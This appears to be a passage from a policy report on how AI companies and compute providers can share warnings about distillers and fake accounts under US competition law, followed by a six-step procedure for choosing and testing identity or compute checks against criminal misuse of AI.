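Some companies already share information, despite the uncertainty about competition law described earlier. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, but Anthropic, Google and the forum declined to comment.

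Confidentiality limits what companies can share. Some large customers refuse to let a model company keep their prompts, or use servers with no internet connection (Haslam 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*). A model company that promises not to keep prompts has none to compare with a competitor's, but it still has account details and payment records. These are often enough to connect a new account with one that another company has banned. An article in Issues in Science and Technology similarly argues that compute providers could report customers' identities to the government without revealing the private content of their work.

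Sharing also spreads mistakes. A company that one provider wrongly identifies as a distiller could lose access to every model and cluster at once, without knowing why. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence as well as the name, setting an expiry date for the warning, and, once an investigation is over, telling the customer how to appeal.

Competition law matters because many of these providers are competitors. According to Lawfare, the main concern is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law that prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". If five model companies agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer might sue them. The risk is lower if each company receives the same warning and decides for itself whether to refuse the customer.

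Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that US competition authorities' 2014 statement on cybersecurity covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and distinguishes it from sensitive commercial information about prices, output, costs, customers and strategic plans. Under this distinction, most signs of a fake account are clearly technical. A compute provider's records are harder to classify, because a renter's name and cluster size are information about customers and output even when the renter is suspicious.

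A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would add some protection. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) says current law allows companies to share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats. The bill would give AI developers that work together in good faith on a covered security risk an affirmative defence, which can defeat a lawsuit but does not stop anyone from bringing one. The summary refers to AI developers, so it is unclear whether a company that only rents out chips would benefit.

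*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports legislation of this kind because uncertainty about the law can deter legitimate cooperation. Officials have been more doubtful. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it.

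If Kanter is right, companies mainly need the government to say so in writing. US guidelines on cooperation between competitors would be a natural place for this, but the authorities withdrew them without a replacement near the end of the previous administration, according to CEI, a free-market advocacy group. The authorities have since asked for comments on new ones. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned exchange through a business review. A clear statement like the one from 2014 is probably enough for sharing signs of fake accounts. A broad exemption would be riskier, because companies could also use it to discuss prices or when to release new models.

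Congress is also considering a proposal for NIST, the US standards agency, to advise companies on distillation attacks (Johnson, October 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Common definitions would make warnings easier to compare.

A government office could also collect warnings and pass on only what each provider needs. Compute providers could then report large rentals without showing them to competitors, and the office could add up a customer's contracts across data centres. The White House's 2025 plan for AI called for a centre where companies could share and analyse such information. The office would need enough staff to read the reports, and foreign data centres might refuse to send their customers' details to the US government.

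### A procedure for choosing

Someone choosing a check can work through six steps. The examples follow a government that wants to keep criminals from using AI to write exploits.

1. **Name the harm.** "Misuse of AI" is too vague to tell anyone whom to check. "Criminals break into hospitals with exploits that a model wrote" identifies the actor and the capability.

2. **Find the route.** List what the actor needs and everywhere it could get it. Criminals need a model that can write working exploits, which might be a hosted model, an open-weight model or a stolen account. If an open-weight model already does the job as well as the hosted ones, an identity check will achieve little, and the money is better spent on helping hospitals repair their systems.

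3. **Choose the check.** If hosted models are clearly ahead, API verification is the right choice here, because the criminals can do without large numbers of rented chips. The companies with the strongest models should adopt it together. For an actor that needs both answers and chips, a government should use both checks and connect them through warnings.

4. **Set the trigger.** A request to write exploits is a better trigger than heavy use, since AISI's tests put the cost of one long simulated attack at $85 or less. Customers who only want to review or repair code should not face the check. For a company training a large model, the amount of computing power is the better trigger.

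5. **Test it with trial customers.** Some testers should pose as criminals with false papers, and others should be real security professionals, including people from very small firms. If 6 of 30 false applicants get through, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. With 60 out of 300, the range narrows to about 16% to 25%. Wrongful refusals need large trials too. If a company refuses none of 30 honest applicants, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, and it would take about 300 applicants without a refusal to show that the rate is probably below 1%.

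6. **Revise.** The government should set a date for repeating the trial and also name events that would bring it forward, such as a new open-weight model or a discovery that criminals are passing the check with stolen accounts. If open-weight models catch up at writing exploits, companies can drop the identity check for that capability. A threshold on computing power should fall as training becomes more efficient.
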